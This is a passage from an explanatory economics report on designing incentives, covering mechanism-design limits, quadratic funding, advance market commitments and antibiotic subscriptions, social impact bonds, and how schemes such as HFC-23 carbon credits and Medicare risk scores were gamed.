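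The regulator can reduce the subsidies by consulting fewer people. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, studied a version of these subsidies in which everyone receives the sum of the benefits that others report, so the total grows with the square of the number consulted. They suggested asking a random sample, and in one simulation the best sample from a population of a million was 238 people. However, an unrepresentative sample can lead to the wrong decision for everybody.

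The government could also accept a weaker incentive for honesty, under which telling the truth is each party's best choice on average if the others tell the truth too. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed that such a scheme can be efficient and balance its budget. But some parties may expect to lose by taking part and would refuse if they had the choice.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that this weaker honesty is not enough if participation is voluntary. They considered one buyer and one seller who each know their own valuation but not the other's. If the valuations are independent and their possible ranges overlap, no scheme without an outside subsidy can ensure that a trade happens exactly when it is worthwhile. The theorem also assumes that every value within each range is possible. If the seller's cost could only be 10 or 40 and the buyer's benefit could only be 0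 or 30, a fixed price of 20 would produce every worthwhile trade.

Suppose instead that the town's benefit and the factory's cost could each be anything from 0 to 120, with every value equally likely. The smallest subsidy that would make every worthwhile clean-up happen is 20, which equals the average gain from those clean-ups. Without a subsidy, the best scheme produces a clean-up only when the benefit exceeds the cost by at least 30, and it achieves 84 per cent of the possible gain.

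The town and factory can get this result if each names a price and they split the difference when the town's is higher. The factory asks for more than its cost because a slightly higher price loses only the deals that were worth almost nothing to it and improves all the others, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains using the sale of a piano. If the benefit is 70 and the cost 50, the town offers about 57 and the factory asks for about 63, so they make no deal and miss a gain of 20. Coase's bargaining can therefore fail even between two parties who can negotiate at no cost.

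The table shows what each kind of scheme gives up.

| Scheme | Always efficient? | Balanced budget? | Voluntary? | Truth dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves with outside money | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Splitting the difference | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed price that either side can refuse | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Governments often give up voluntary participation, since they can compel a factory to pay a Pigouvian charge. Private bargainers cannot compel each other, so they usually give up some efficiency instead.

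Myerson and Satterthwaite's result depends on hidden information. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) study games without hidden valuations and design transfers that sum to zero and leave nobody worse off. Requiring that nobody loses can still keep welfare below its maximum. In some of their examples, giving extra weight to one participant's gains makes it impossible to benefit anyone.

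### When participants collude

Reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism only for parties that act alone. Green and Laffont point out that any two people can get what they want by both reporting a huge, fictitious benefit. If Upton and Norton each report 100, neither town is essential any longer, because the other's 100 would cover the factory's cost of 50. Both towns then pay nothing, and the outside funder pays the full 200 that the factory receives.

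Quadratic funding has a similar weakness. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2018 as a way to pay for public goods such as free software. People donate to projects they like, and a matching fund tops up each project until

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the fund. If one person gives $100, the project receives $100 and no match. Broad support therefore counts for much more than one rich donor.

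The formula also deals with free riding, where people leave others to pay for something they all use. Suppose Maya's donation accounts for a tenth of the sum of square roots. One more dollar from her then raises the project's funding by about $10, so she keeps giving until $10 of extra funding is worth only $1 to her, or 10 cents per dollar. A donor who accounts for a fifth of the sum stops at 20 cents per dollar. All the donors' shares add up to one, so the last dollar of funding is worth exactly $1 to them together, which makes the level of funding efficient. This works only if the fund can pay every match and donors act independently.

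Coordinated donors can exploit the formula. If ten friends each give $100 to a sham project, it receives (10 × 10)² = $10,000, which they can split to take home $1,000 each. One person with 100 fake accounts can turn $100 into $10,000 by giving $1 from each. If the fund is limited and the organisers scale down every match to fit, the cheats take money from honest projects.

Gitcoin, a platform that has used quadratic funding for open-source software since 2019, has responded by checking donors' identities and reducing the match for groups that support the same projects. Reducing the match makes collusion less profitable, but it can also penalise neighbours who sincerely support the same park.

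### When the designer chooses the wrong target

Even if everyone responds to a scheme as its designer intended, the scheme may target a poor proxy for welfare. Researchers who study cooperation usually judge incentives by how often people cooperate and how little the incentives cost. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows that schemes designed for either target can lower welfare, defined as everyone's payoffs minus the scheme's cost.

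In one version of their model, people can pay a cost c to give somebody else a larger benefit b. They tend to copy those who earn more, so cooperation becomes rarer without support. An institution spends θ on rewarding each cooperator, who receives aθ. If a is 0.8, a fifth of the money is lost on the way. Each cooperator then adds

b − c − (1 − a)θ

to welfare. Larger rewards make cooperation more common but waste more money.

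The next table gives long-run averages, calculated from the model's formulas, for a population of 100 with b = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.8. People in this population respond only weakly to differences in earnings.

| Reward per cooperator | Cooperation | Welfare per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 1.28 | 50% | 0.37 |
| 4.05 | 90% | 0.17 |
| 7.08 | 99% | −0.41 |

A moderate reward raises welfare, but insisting on 90 per cent cooperation would leave people worse off than having no scheme. The cheapest scheme that meets a cooperation target may be too small if cooperators gain more than a dollar from each dollar the institution spends.

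Nguyen and colleagues also compare rewards with punishments. When the two are equally efficient in a population of 100, rewards produce more welfare as long as each dollar spent changes the recipient's payoff by at least about 9 cents. Punishments can do better if they are sufficiently more efficient than rewards. In the simulations, however, it was often best not to punish, except when the benefit of cooperating was exceptionally large compared with its cost.

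These results come from a model, not data. Nguyen and colleagues count welfare only in periods when some people cooperate and others do not, so a slow change in behaviour counts for more than a quick one. This makes their exact optimum less reliable than the general point that more cooperation can cost more than it is worth. Their case against punishment does not extend to Pigouvian charges, because in the model whatever a punished person loses is wasted, whereas a government can spend the money it collects from a polluter.

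## Can public bodies pay for results that markets do not reward?

Some valuable products would lose money, and charges on pollution do not change that. The drug for a rare disease that would add $50 million to welfare but lose its maker $20 million needs money from somebody other than its buyers. Such products are probably common, since innovators keep only a few per cent of the value they create. A government or charity can give a grant, which pays for work before anybody knows whether it will succeed, or it can promise to pay only for results.

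### Grants or results?

Suppose two laboratories each need $10 million to develop a vaccine. Laboratory A has a 40 per cent chance of success and laboratory B has 5 per cent. Each knows its own chance, but the funder doesn't, and both write promising applications. A funder that gives grants may well choose B. If it instead offers $50 million for a working vaccine, A can expect $20 million on average and B only $2.5 million, so only A starts work.

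The offer helps only if A can first raise $10 million. A small company may be unable to borrow it, and investors will want a high return for taking a 60 per cent chance of losing everything. A government that supports hundreds of projects can bear that risk more cheaply. The funder also has to describe the result in advance. Nobody in 1927 could have written a contract for penicillin, which Alexander Fleming found by accident the following year.

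Grants suit early research, and payment for results suits work with a clear end point. Many products need both. CARB-X, a partnership that funds early antibiotic development, received a new $60 million commitment from the Novo Nordisk Foundation in November 2026 (CARB-X, 2026). The companies it supports will still need buyers for the finished drugs.

### Promising to buy a vaccine

Drug companies have long been reluctant to develop vaccines for poor countries because they expect little return, according to *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011). Even a buyer with money may not persuade them. Suppose a factory costs $200 million and can make 100 million doses for a further $1 each. The company needs $3 a dose to break even. But once the factory exists, a government can offer $2, and the company will accept because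 recovering half the cost of the factory is better than recovering none. A company that foresees this will not build the factory. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

An advance market commitment deals with it by fixing the terms before the company invests:

1. Donors sign a binding promise to top up the price of any vaccine that meets a stated standard.
2. The top-up covers a limited number of doses, so donors know the most they can spend.
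3. In return, the company agrees to a price cap, close to the cost of production, on the doses it sells afterwards.
4. Countries that want the vaccine pay a small part of the price. If no country wants it, the donors pay nothing.

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to a pilot for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), who helped design the terms, describe them in *Advance Market Commitments*. The price was capped at $3.50 a dose for ten years, and the expected need was 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent of the need, secured the same share of the fund, $225 million. The fund added $3.50 a dose to the price of the company's first doses, bringing it to $7, until that share ran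 out after about 64 million doses, just over two years' supply.

Linking each company's share of the fund to its promised output gave companies a reason to build large factories. If donors had paid a top-up on every dose until the fund ran out, a sole supplier with a small factory would eventually have collected all $1.5 billion, and a larger factory would only have let it collect the money sooner.

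The donors had to set a price without knowing the lowest that companies would accept. Kremer and colleagues argue that the donors were right to risk paying too much. A price of $2 would have saved $1.50 a dose. If other health programmes could gain a year of healthy life for $1,638 (the average income per person in the eligible countries), that saving would buy 0.0009 years. If the companies had refused to supply at $2, each missing dose would have meant losing about 0.061 years, even after the donors spent the money elsewhere. The lower price was therefore worth trying only if the risk of refusal was below 1.5 per cent.

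How low a price donors should have offered depends heavily on what else the money could do. If they could have gained a year of healthy life for $150 elsewhere, they should have offered less, even at a 25 per cent risk that suppliers would refuse. The two original suppliers, GSK and Pfizer, stayed in the scheme when the price fell to $2.90, so Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one would probably have accepted less from the start.

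### What did the vaccine commitment cause?

By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, each year of healthy life gained cost about $83. That made the vaccine an excellent purchase, but these figures don't measure what the commitment added. The companies already had vaccines in late-stage trials when donors made their pledge, and they could expect large sales in rich countries.

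Kremer and colleagues estimate the commitment's effect by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, supported both but had a commitment only for the pneumococcal one. In those countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine. At the slower pace, 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

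A comparison with only one other vaccine is weak evidence. It measures the delay for the rotavirus vaccine from 2006, but the World Health Organization did not recommend that vaccine for every region until 2009, which could explain part of the delay. *Unjournal Evals*, The Unjournal's set of public reviews of the paper, calls for further checks on the paper's estimates.

The commitment could have been worthwhile even if it caused only a small part of the difference. If it caused a tenth, the $1.5 billion top-up bought each year of healthy life for about $1,250, which is below the $1,638 benchmark. But if other programmes could buy a year of healthy life for $150, the commitment was the better choice only if it caused more than 10 million of the 12 million years.

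The pilot also provides little evidence about vaccines that are far from ready. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) uses a theoretical model to show that the best terms depend on how close a product is to market. Vaccines further from market may offer larger benefits, but they attract less political support because companies with a nearly finished product lobby harder and politicians want successes while they are still in office.

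### Antibiotics that should stay on the shelf

Advance market commitments still pay by the dose, which suits a vaccine that every child should have but not a new antibiotic. Bacteria develop resistance to the drugs they are exposed to, so doctors should save a new antibiotic for infections that older drugs cannot cure. A company paid by volume therefore earns almost nothing from a new antibiotic unless doctors overuse it. The American company Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic against resistant infections in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April.

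Britain's health service is trying a subscription, a fixed yearly fee for access to a drug no matter how little doctors use it. It signed the world's first such contracts in July 2022, for two antibiotics, according to *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK* by NICE, the body that judges whether treatments are good value for the health service. Under the permanent scheme, set out in NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*, NICE convenes a panel of experts to score each drug against published criteria, and the score determines the fee.

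| Share of the maximum score | Yearly fee in England |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | £20 million |
| 70–79% | £15 million |
| 60–69% | £10 million |
| 50–59% | £5 million |
| Below 50% | No subscription |

The company must guarantee supply, meet environmental standards in its factories and stop tying its sales representatives' pay to antibiotic sales. Contracts initially last three years, and the health service can extend them to a total of 15 years.

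Two features may weaken the incentive. The health service can move a drug to a lower band or end the contract if it decides the drug has become less valuable, so some of the hold-up problem remains. Companies also have a strong reason to dispute the scoring, because a single point at a threshold is worth £5 million a year.

NHS England invited bids for the permanent scheme in August 2024. In June 2026 a health minister told Parliament that NHS England would probably award contracts in November and that they would start in early 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Antimicrobials* (2026). The pilot cannot show whether subscriptions lead companies to develop new antibiotics, because both of its drugs already existed.

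England's fees are also small. The top fee would total £300 million over 15 years, whereas Kevin Outterson estimated in 2021 that a new antibiotic needs worldwide subscriptions of about $3.1 billion over ten years. All countries gain from a new antibiotic, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

The United States could make the largest difference. Its PASTEUR Act would pay between $75 million and $300 million a year for each drug, with the amount again set by a score. CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development* explains that sponsors added the scoring system because some lawmakers thought officials would otherwise have too much discretion. According to AMR.Solutions' *House PASTEUR Act of 2026 Section by Section* (2026), contracts would stay in force even if the government later removed the bacterium a drug targets from its list of threats.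 This would give companies some protection against hold-up.

The sponsors propose to spend $6 billion (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, *PASTEUR Act 2026 One Pager*, 2026), enough for ten-year contracts for two drugs at the highest rate or eight at the lowest. Members of Congress first introduced the bill in 2020, but no version had reached a floor vote by February 2026, when House members introduced a new one. Senators introduced theirs in June (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Bennet Introduce PASTEUR Act to Fight Antimicrobial Resistance*, 2026). Both bills went to committee and will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

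DZIF's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026) describes two measures that the European Union adopted on 25 November 2026. The first is a shared subscription that member states may choose to join. The second lets a company that develops a priority antibiotic earn a voucher that delays competition for a different medicine. The voucher costs governments nothing at first, but patients and insurers pay more for the other medicine. The voucher's value depends on how well that medicine sells rather than on how much good the antibiotic does.

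### Prizes and patent buyouts

A prize is the simplest way to pay for results, but even an easily measured result needs judges who will accept it. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. The clockmaker John Harrison built a watch that met the standard on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62. The judges, some of whom preferred a rival method based on the moon, demanded further tests and details of the design. Harrison received his last large payment in 1773, when he was 80.

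A prize alone doesn't make an invention cheap, because the winner may also hold a patent. A government can solve this by buying the patent and letting anyone use the invention. France did so in 1839 with Louis Daguerre's photographic process, in return for a lifelong pension. A fair price is hard to set. Michael Kremer suggested in 1998 that the government hold an auction and pay the inventor more than the highest bid, because bidders offer only what they could earn from the patent, not what it is worth to society. To keep the bids serious, the government would sell a small share of the patents, chosen at random, to the highest bidders.

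The drug for a rare disease costs $100 million to develop but could earn only $80 million. Suppose the government pays one and a half times the highest bid, but sells one patent in ten to the bidder. The developer receives $120 million nine times out of ten and $80 million otherwise, an average of $116 million, which is enough to justify developing the drug. Whenever the government buys the patent, competition brings the drug's price down to almost nothing and every patient can have it.

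The auction is vulnerable to collusion. If the developer asks a friend to bid $200 million, the government will usually pay $300 million. If the friend has to buy the patent instead, the developer can hand the money back. Basing the price on the third-highest bid would make this harder, but few patents for rare diseases would attract many bidders.

### Social impact bonds

Social programmes rarely produce anything a company could sell. With a social impact bond, private investors pay for a programme, and the government repays them with a return if the programme achieves an agreed result. The first began in 2010 at Peterborough prison in England. Seventeen investors, mostly charitable trusts, paid £5 million to help men leaving prison after sentences of less than a year.

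Independent evaluators compared the men's reconvictions in the year after release with those of similar prisoners from elsewhere. They counted every eligible man, whether or not he accepted help, so the programme could not improve its results by choosing the easiest cases. The investors would get their money back with a return if reconvictions fell by 10 per cent in any group of about 1,000 men, or by 7.5 per cent across all the groups.

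Reconvictions were 8.4 per cent lower in the first group and 9.7 per cent lower in the second, or about 9 per cent overall. The investors earned roughly 3 per cent a year. The government cancelled the scheme for the third group because it was introducing supervision for all prisoners with short sentences, which would have removed the comparison group. The results are fairly good evidence that the help worked, although the men may have differed from the comparison group in ways that did not appear in their criminal records. The results do not show that the bond achieved more than an ordinary grant for the same help would have.

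Later bonds had mixed results. A programme for teenagers at New York's Rikers Island jail did not reduce reoffending, so the city paid nothing. Goldman Sachs had lent $7.2 million, but a charity founded by Michael Bloomberg had guaranteed $6 million of it and bore most of the loss. In Utah, a test had marked 110 preschool children as likely to need special education. Only one needed it in the first year, so investors received payments. Critics replied that nobody had shown how many would have needed it without the preschool programme.

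A bond for girls' education in Rajasthan, India, had a better comparison because evaluators randomly chose which villages received the programme. Pupils' learning gains reached 160 per cent of the target. But when Alec Fraser and colleagues reviewed research on social impact bonds in 2018, they found little evidence on whether the bonds outperform other ways of paying for the same services. Bonds also need contracts, investors and evaluators, which can be expensive for a small programme.

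### Paying for public goods afterwards

Open-source software is hard to fund because anyone can use it without paying. Since 2021 Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has paid projects after they have proved useful. It adopted this approach with Vitalik Buterin, who also helped to propose quadratic funding. They reasoned that it is easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be useful. Developers who expect such rewards can raise money from investors in the meantime.

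The first round divided $1 million among 58 projects. The third, which ended in January 2024, divided 30 million of the network's own tokens, then worth roughly $100 million, among 501 projects. Fewer than 150 voters had to assess more than 600 candidates, too many for anyone to examine closely, so well-known projects had an advantage.

In the fourth round, later in 2024, voters weighted measures such as transactions and users, and a formula divided the money. This was more consistent, but it brought back the usual problem with proxies, because automated accounts can generate transactions cheaply. Optimism tried to limit this by including some measures that counted only users it trusted.

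These rounds show that a community can distribute large sums for past work, but not how much extra work the rewards caused. The developers had already written the software. The rewards can change what developers do next only if they believe future rounds will reward that work, and Optimism has changed its rules and budget from round to round. A vaccine company with a signed commitment has a much firmer promise.

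### Which results are worth paying for?

The schemes differ in what they measure, who judges it and who loses money if the work fails.

| Scheme | What is measured | Who judges | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance market commitment | Doses of an approved vaccine | An expert committee, and countries that choose to buy | The company |
| Antibiotic subscription | The drug's value to the health service | An expert panel | The company during development |
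| Prize | A stated achievement | A jury | The competitors |
| Patent buyout | What rivals would pay for the patent | Bidders | The inventor |
| Social impact bond | A change in people's lives, such as fewer reconvictions | Independent evaluators | Investors or their guarantors |
| Retroactive funding | Usefulness so far | Voters or a formula | Developers and their backers |

Payment for results works best when somebody can verify the result, attribute it to the work and be confident that it closely reflects the goal. A vaccine dose meets all three conditions because donors can count it and know who made it, and trials have shown how well it protects a child. Reconvictions are easy to count, but they depend on the police and the local job market as well as the work being paid for, so the payer needs a good comparison group. An antibiotic's value to the health service closely reflects the goal,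 but the payer has to trust a panel's judgement of that value.

When a result fails these tests badly, a grant is often safer, for the same reason that Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner should not pay a builder for speed. A charity paid only for each homeless person it houses has a reason to neglect the people who are hardest to house. A grant removes that reason, although the funder then has to trust the charity to work hard.

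## How do the new incentives fail in their turn?

Carbon taxes, vaccine commitments and hospital penalties all attach money to something officials can measure. The most serious objection to system-level change is that the new measure is a proxy too. Companies will game it if doing so is profitable. The officials who choose it have their own incentives and know less than the companies do. A bad rule can also do more damage than a bad company, because it applies to every competitor.

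### Paying factories to destroy a gas

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. Projects in developing countries could earn credits for cutting emissions under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that began issuing credits in 2006. They sold the credits to polluters in rich countries, who could then emit more. Destroying a ton of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, each standing for a ton of carbon dioxide.

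Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, estimate that the equipment for destroying HFC-23 costs about $13.6 million, plus $35,000 a year to run. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tons of refrigerant a year and credits sell for $10. If its HFC-23 waste is 1.5 per cent of its output, as in the best-run American factories, it earns $17.6 million a year by destroying the gas. If the waste is 3 per cent, it earns $35.1 million.

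The scheme's designers foresaw some of this. They barred new factories and capped each factory's credits according to its past output and its lowest past rate of waste, up to 3 per cent. But they announced the scheme in 2003 and counted output through 2004, so factories had time to raise their caps. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for it. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2010) reported that yearly output of the refrigerant often just matched or exceeded the amount eligible for credits.

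Similar projects in Russia went further. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste gas rose sharply after crediting began in 2008. Waste of another gas, sulphur hexafluoride, reached as much as 85 times the standard international estimate.

Munnings and colleagues accept that factories gamed the rules but argue that over-crediting and under-crediting roughly cancelled out. Refrigerant production was growing, and factories earned nothing for destroying gas above their fixed limits. In the middle scenario for 12 projects, factories received credits for 5,926 tons of HFC-23 that would not have existed without the scheme, and destroyed 5,941 tons without credit. This result depends on a guess about how fast production would have grown without the scheme. Under other guesses, the scheme credited anywhere from 7,977 tons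 too many to 34,000 tons too few. The evidence that factories made extra gas is therefore much stronger than the evidence about the scheme's net effect.

Some carbon credits were worse than those for HFC-23. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which account for about a fifth of all credits issued. It estimates that less than 16 per cent of the credits from these projects represent real emission reductions.

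| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Sulphur hexafluoride destruction | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Forest management in the United States | 0% |

Destroying HFC-23 did best because factories had no other reason to do it, whereas developers would probably have built the Chinese wind farms anyway. American forest owners earned credits if their land held more carbon than the regional average, so owners who already cut few trees could collect credits without changing anything.

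Probst and colleagues counted an effect as zero when studies found it was not statistically significant. Estimates for single forests also vary a lot between studies. But the average would still be low even if these figures were somewhat wrong, and the analysis leaves out the risk that protected forests later burn down.

### Making patients look sicker

Under Medicare Advantage, Medicare pays private insurers a yearly sum for each person they enrol. If it paid the same for everyone, insurers would profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. Medicare therefore multiplies a base payment by a risk score, which rises with the number and seriousness of a patient's recorded diagnoses. If the base payment is $12,000 and a diagnosis adds 0.2 to the score, the insurer gets another $2,400 for recording it, whether or not the patient needs more treatment.

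MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that the government will spend $76 billion (14 per cent) more on Medicare Advantage plans in 2026 than it would if their members were in traditional Medicare. More intensive recording of diagnoses accounts for $22 billion. Another $57 billion comes from favourable selection, meaning that the plans' members tend to need less care than their risk scores predict. Without these two effects, the plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

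Much of the extra recording may be accurate. Doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to write down every condition, and the government calculated the payments from those doctors' records. An insurer that records more thoroughly is therefore overpaid even if every diagnosis is correct. Some diagnoses are also wrong. Federal audits of a Humana plan and a UnitedHealthcare plan found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*.

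Insurers dispute the commission's estimate. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for an industry group, cites an analysis in which leaders of the agency that runs Medicare put the difference in recording at only 1.5 to 2 per cent. The Congressional Budget Office's newer estimate, from July, is closer to the commission's. According to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026), the office found that recording adds about 4 per cent to costs, and that federal spending on a person rises by roughly 15 per cent when they move from traditional Medicare to a private plan.

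### Did readmission penalties cost lives?

Since October 2012, Medicare has also cut payments to hospitals where unusually many patients are readmitted within 30 days of discharge. A readmission often means the hospital sent the patient home too early or arranged poor follow-up care. But a hospital can also lower its readmission rate by treating returning patients without formally admitting them, or by turning away people who need to be admitted.

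Readmission rates fell, but partly because of a change in how diagnoses were recorded. Medicare adjusts each hospital's rate for how sick its patients are, and around the time it announced the penalties, it began to accept more diagnoses on each claim. This made patients look sicker, which lowered the adjusted rates even if just as many patients came back. Christopher Ody and colleagues (2019) found that correcting for this change removed about half of the apparent improvement.

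Rishi Wadhera and colleagues (2018) raised the possibility that the programme had increased deaths. In about 8 million hospital stays, deaths within 30 days of discharge rose among patients with heart failure or pneumonia after the programme began, but not among those with heart attacks. However, deaths from heart failure had already been rising, and the researchers found no significant link between the programme and deaths within 45 days of admission. Rohan Khera and colleagues (2018) found no change in the trend in deaths when the programme was announced or took effect.

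In a 2021 paper, Atul Gupta compared hospitals that faced stronger penalties with hospitals that faced weaker ones. He concluded that better care explained part of the fall in readmissions and that hospitals' choices about whom to readmit explained much of the rest. He also found that deaths among heart attack patients fell. His comparison between hospitals is better evidence than a change in a national trend, so the claim that the penalties killed people remains unproven.

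### When a fine becomes a price

An incentive can also weaken people's other reasons to behave well, an effect called crowding out. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, about $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled at these centres and stayed high after the fine ended.

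One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents had feared something worse, such as losing their place, and learned from the fine that lateness would cost them only 10 shekels. If guilt mattered, any fine might do harm, but if parents learned that the penalty was small, a larger fine would have worked.

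Ten centres are a small sample, and many incentives do not backfire. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2013) reviewed field studies of rewards for giving blood, a standard example of an act that payment might discourage, and found that 18 of 19 rewards increased donations. In 2002, Ireland introduced a charge of 15 cents on plastic bags, which reduced their use by about 90 per cent even though the sum was trivial for most shoppers.

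Crowding out matters less for a Pigouvian charge, which is supposed to be a price. If the fine had covered the full cost of the teacher's time and inconvenience, a parent who chose to pay it would have done no harm overall. A charge far below the damage is dangerous because a company that had held back on moral grounds may treat paying it as permission to do the damage.

### Who writes the rules, and what do they know?

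George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a rule raises prices by $5 a year for 10 million households and gives the $50 million to five companies. Each company gains $10 million and will spend heavily to keep the rule, but no household will hire a lobbyist to save $5. Stigler pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed any new major carrier to start since 1938.

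Insurers have a similar advantage over taxpayers. In January 2026 the agency that runs Medicare proposed to raise payments to private plans by 0.09 per cent for 2027 and to update the model behind the risk scores. It received nearly 47,000 comments, a record (Becker's, *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*). In April it kept the old model and raised payments by 2.48 per cent, or over $13 billion (AHA 2026). Newer data on medical spending explain roughly 0.4 percentage points of the difference. The rest fits Stigler's theory, though some objections to the new model may have been sound.

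Even regulators who want only the public good face the problem that Friedrich Hayek described in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which lorry is half empty today, and no central body can collect it. Prices let people act on it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less, without needing to know why.

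American rules on coal smoke illustrate both objections. After 1977 the government required new coal power stations to remove a set share of the sulphur from their smoke, even if their coal contained little sulphur. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler describe how producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states supported the rule because it took away the advantage of cleaner western coal. Power stations had to install expensive equipment where switching to cleaner coal might have been cheaper.

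In 1990 Congress instead chose tradable permits for sulphur dioxide. Many power stations switched to western coal, which cheaper rail transport had made affordable, and the cuts cost much less than expected. Officials set total emissions but left the method to people who knew each plant. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to prefer charges and permits to detailed instructions, but a weaker reason to leave pollution unregulated. He wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that prices do not reflect the harm from factory smoke.

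Capture is not inevitable either. Congress opened the airline market in 1978, although most of the large airlines had opposed the change.

### Is a flawed rule better than none?

The economist Harold Demsetz complained in 1969 that people often compare a real market with an ideal government. It is just as unfair to compare a real government with an ideal market. A rule with known flaws should be compared with the market as it would be without that rule, and that market also rewards the wrong things.

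For private Medicare plans, the alternative is to pay insurers without counting diagnoses, as Medicare mostly did before 2004. Joseph Newhouse and colleagues (2012) found that risk scores based on diagnoses, along with related reforms, largely stopped insurers from gaining by attracting healthier people. Jason Brown and colleagues (2014) found that insurers began to enrol people with higher scores, but chose those whose care cost little relative to their score. The researchers saw no evidence that overpayments fell. The flawed scoring rule may therefore have made insurers more willing to enrol sick people without saving taxpayers money.

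Private plans may also save real resources. They spend 15 to 18 per cent less on medical care than traditional Medicare would have, according to *MedPAC June 2026 Report to Congress Detailed Summary*. The government still pays more because of how it measures risk.

Some errors in a rule only waste money, while others add to the harm. If a polluter buys 100 credits and emits another 100 tons, total emissions rise by 32 tons when 68 of the credits are real, and by 84 tons when only 16 are. Either way, the climate would be better off without the credits. If a government had paid the HFC-23 factories directly and nobody had used the reductions to justify other emissions, the same gaming would have wasted money, but the payments would still have reduced emissions.

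### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to measure more things. If a school's funding depends only on reading and arithmetic, adding even a crude measure of time spent on art may help. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns that extra measures make it harder for people to see what they should do, and harder for the designer to spot gaming. Extra measures can also be expensive. Medicare will pay private plans about $16 billion in 2026 for high ratings for quality, which MedPAC thinks reveal little about the quality of care.

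Random audits let a regulator check only a few records, but the penalty has to rise as the chance of being caught falls. Suppose a false diagnosis earns an insurer $3,000 and auditors check one record in 20. If the insurer only has to repay what auditors find, it keeps $2,850 on average. To make lying unprofitable, the fine must exceed $57,000 on top of repayment. Auditors could instead estimate the share of false diagnoses from a sample and reclaim that share of all payments. This avoids the huge fine, but an unlucky sample can make an honest insurer pay for errors it did not make.

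A regulator can also hide or randomise the criteria. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies an agent who has two tasks and alone knows which is easier, while the principal wants both done. Suppose a hospital manager has ten hours to divide between reducing infections and reducing waiting times, and finds waiting times slightly easier to reduce. If each hour earns $10 on either task, the manager spends all ten on waiting times. Now suppose a coin toss after the work decides which task pays $16 an hour and which pays $4.

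| Hours on waiting times | Hours on infections | Pay if waiting times win | Pay if infections win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | $160 | $40 |
| 5 | 5 | $100 | $100 |

Average pay is the same, but a manager who dislikes risk will split their time fairly evenly. A manager who still favours one task bears some risk, and the principal has to compensate them for it. Ederer and colleagues prove that random criteria can beat transparent ones when, for example, the agent only slightly prefers one task. They also show that transparent criteria are better if the agent is not risk-averse enough or the principal has little need for balance. A large insurer that can absorb a bad year may therefore respond less to random criteria than an employee would.

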